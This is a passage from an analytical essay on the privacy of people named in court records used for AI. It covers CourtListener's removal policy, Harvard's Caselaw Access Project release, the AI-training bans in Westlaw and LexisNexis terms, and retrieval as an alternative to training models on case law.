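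The free expression argument looks weaker since the Lexbase ruling on unedited judgments. But the ruling didn't deal with archives, and a European court would have trouble enforcing any order in California. The advice to go back to the original court helps parties more than it helps witnesses, who may not have had a lawyer or known they could ask the court.

This policy also weakens the removal process for the Pile of Law, which starts with a request to the original publisher. CourtListener normally refuses to delete documents, so most people who use that process will need the dataset's maintainers to make an exception.

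AI assistants have opened another gap in CourtListener's removal policy, which mentions only search engines. The Free Law Project's *Legal APIs and Data* describes bulk files of case law, APIs and a server that connects assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT directly to CourtListener. Reading the site is free, but the Free Law Project offers these services through memberships and commercial agreements. Cases hidden from search engines are still in the database, so an assistant with a live connection can probably find them. A landlord who would never have thought of searching CourtListener could then find a tenant's case by asking a chatbot about the tenant.

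The Free Law Project could reduce this risk by applying its search engine blocks to live requests from assistants, at least when the user asks about a person rather than a point of law. It could also leave hidden cases out of the bulk files. Marking them would be less safe, because every buyer could then see who had asked for privacy.

### Harvard's Caselaw Access Project

For the Caselaw Access Project, Harvard Law School's library scanned 38.6 million pages from almost 40,000 books of American court decisions. A startup called Ravel Law paid for the work and in return got about six years of exclusive commercial use. The restrictions ended on March 1, 2024, and nearly 7 million decisions became free for anyone to copy, according to Ziegler (2024), who led the project for most of its life.

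LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters' main rival in legal research, bought Ravel in 2017 and inherited the contract, which gave it exclusive commercial rights to text that nobody owned. Harvard had insisted that if Ravel or its buyer stopped giving the public free access, all the data would become free immediately. Until 2024, Harvard offered its bulk files only to researchers it had verified as non-commercial.

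The project did its most careful redaction to avoid lawsuits from publishers, not to protect privacy. Many of the books contained headnotes and other notes by publishers with a history of suing, so the team had to find this material in every volume still under copyright, cut it from the text and black it out in the scans. Ziegler calls such notes "pollution" when publishers mix them with the official law. This work took resources that might have gone into correcting errors in the scanned text. The team did correct the text identifying the parties and the courts, so the names of the people who sued or stood trial are among the most accurate words in the collection.

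The Common Pile's American cases came largely from this release, which means a general model can now learn American case law without taking anything from Westlaw or LexisNexis. It also means nobody can withdraw the data, even if a court later seals one of the decisions.

### What the paid services forbid

The big commercial services ban customers from training AI on their content. LexisNexis' current American terms forbid using its materials "to train (or facilitate the training of) large language models" and similar systems. Customers may upload materials only to "Compliant AI Tools". In Australia, the company's *Global Platform General Terms and Conditions* (2025) allow incidental use with AI tools if the material stays under the customer's control, but prohibit training.

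Thomson Reuters' *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* bar customers from using its property "to train or develop any artificial intelligence". Since January 2026, the company's *AI Usage Policy* (2026) has overridden its other terms where they conflict.

Smaller suppliers are also in dispute over this issue. Clio, a Canadian legal software company, sued Alexi, another Canadian firm, in late 2025. BetaKit reports that the case is over a database central to Clio's own move into AI.

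| Supplier | Who may train on its data | What the data contains | What protects the people named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw | Thomson Reuters, but not its customers | Opinions plus headnotes | Nothing in the training ban itself |
| LexisNexis | Not its customers | Opinions plus the company's own material | A ban on using the service to decide on credit, insurance, jobs or government benefits |
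| CanLII | Disputed. It sued over bulk copying, then settled | Canadian decisions, legislation and commentary | Decisions hidden from search engines |
| CourtListener | Anyone can copy opinions, but bulk access needs a membership or agreement | Opinions, dockets and filings | Cases hidden from search engines on request, and masked or removed on a court order |
| Caselaw Access Project | Anyone, since March 2024 | Opinions without publishers' headnotes | Whatever the courts removed |

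The training bans seem meant to protect the business. An earlier version of the LexisNexis terms, from May 2025, put the ban on AI training directly before a ban on using the service to compete with the company. Thomson Reuters used its own headnotes to train an AI search function for Westlaw, so it has no general objection to training on them. Its AI terms promise customers that it will not use their prompts or uploaded documents to create answers for other users. The people whose cases fill the database are not parties to the contract and get no similar promise.

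Thomson Reuters bans rivals from copying Westlaw's headnotes to protect its copyright, and it would keep the ban even if it replaced every name in the database with a placeholder. Deleting the headnotes would end its copyright claim but leave the people in the opinions as exposed as before.

The bans could still protect people named in court records as a side effect, since other companies that respect them will not train models on Westlaw's large, well-organised collection. But the same opinions are on CourtListener and in Harvard's files, so Westlaw's ban adds little protection for anyone named in a published decision. It may do more for people named only in dockets and filings that the free sites never collected.

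The LexisNexis ban on using the service to decide about credit, insurance or jobs is more useful because it covers harmful uses directly, whether or not AI is involved. It does not mention tenancies, so it might not stop a landlord from using the service to choose tenants. It also binds only the company's customers, so it would not cover a chatbot that learned the same facts elsewhere.

These limits also affect who would gain if lawmakers excluded court records from the training data of general models. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis build specialist legal products, so such a rule would probably leave them free to train on court records while stopping the companies behind competing chatbots from doing so.

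### Retrieval instead of training

Retrieval gives a model access to court records without putting them in its weights. A typical system first splits the documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, much as the researchers who studied judicial bias did with single words. When a user asks a question, the software turns that into numbers too and ranks the passages by how similar they are:

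similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here *a* is the question's list and *b* is the passage's. The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line corrects for how large the numbers are. For example, a question (3, 4) and a passage (4, 3) score 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, while the same question and a passage (4, −3) score 0. Real lists have hundreds of numbers or more. The software gives the highest-scoring passages to the model, which writes its answer from them and can cite the case.

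Ross's search engine already used separate texts for training and searching. It trained on 25,000 memos, with perhaps 100,000 to 150,000 passages in all, and used the ten million opinions only for searching. If a court had sealed one of those opinions, Ross could have deleted it without retraining anything. The memos' questions were about points of law, so training on them probably taught the software little about the people involved.

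Suppose a judge seals the case of Elena Marsh, the invented mother who sued her son's school district. The judge signs the order on a Monday, Marsh sends it to the Free Law Project, and the project removes the file that afternoon. On Tuesday, an assistant with a live connection to CourtListener no longer finds the case. A legal software company that downloaded the bulk files in spring still has it until the company updates its copy. A general model trained on the same files keeps whatever it memorized of the case until its developer replaces the model.

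Removing a record from the source works only where the system checks the source again. A company that saves retrieved pages to speed up its service has to delete those copies too, and an answer that a user has already received stays in that user's chat history. CourtListener acts only when it receives a court order, so someone must send it the order. These are ordinary record-keeping problems that a company can solve file by file.

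Retrieval can still gather scattered records about a named person, but the supplier sees each request and can refuse searches for private individuals, or let verified journalists make them, as HMCTS does with detailed hearing lists. The Swedish Supreme Court's ban on alerts about named people similarly restricted what a database could send its customers. A developer can filter a chatbot's answers too, but has to guess what the model might have memorized.

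Retrieval can't fully replace training, because a chatbot has to understand the judgments it looks up, whereas Ross only had to pick out passages for lawyers who could interpret them. But retrieval can supply the information that a model is most likely to get wrong or keep too long, such as who was accused and whether an appeal succeeded.

Looking up court records also depends on open sources. Westlaw and LexisNexis control which AI tools can use their databases, so a free chatbot must rely on court websites and suppliers like CourtListener. Harvard finished scanning decisions in 2018, so newer ones must come from elsewhere. Most federal filings are still behind PACER's fees, and a general chatbot that looked them up for millions of users would have to pay for each page or depend on copies that someone else had already bought.
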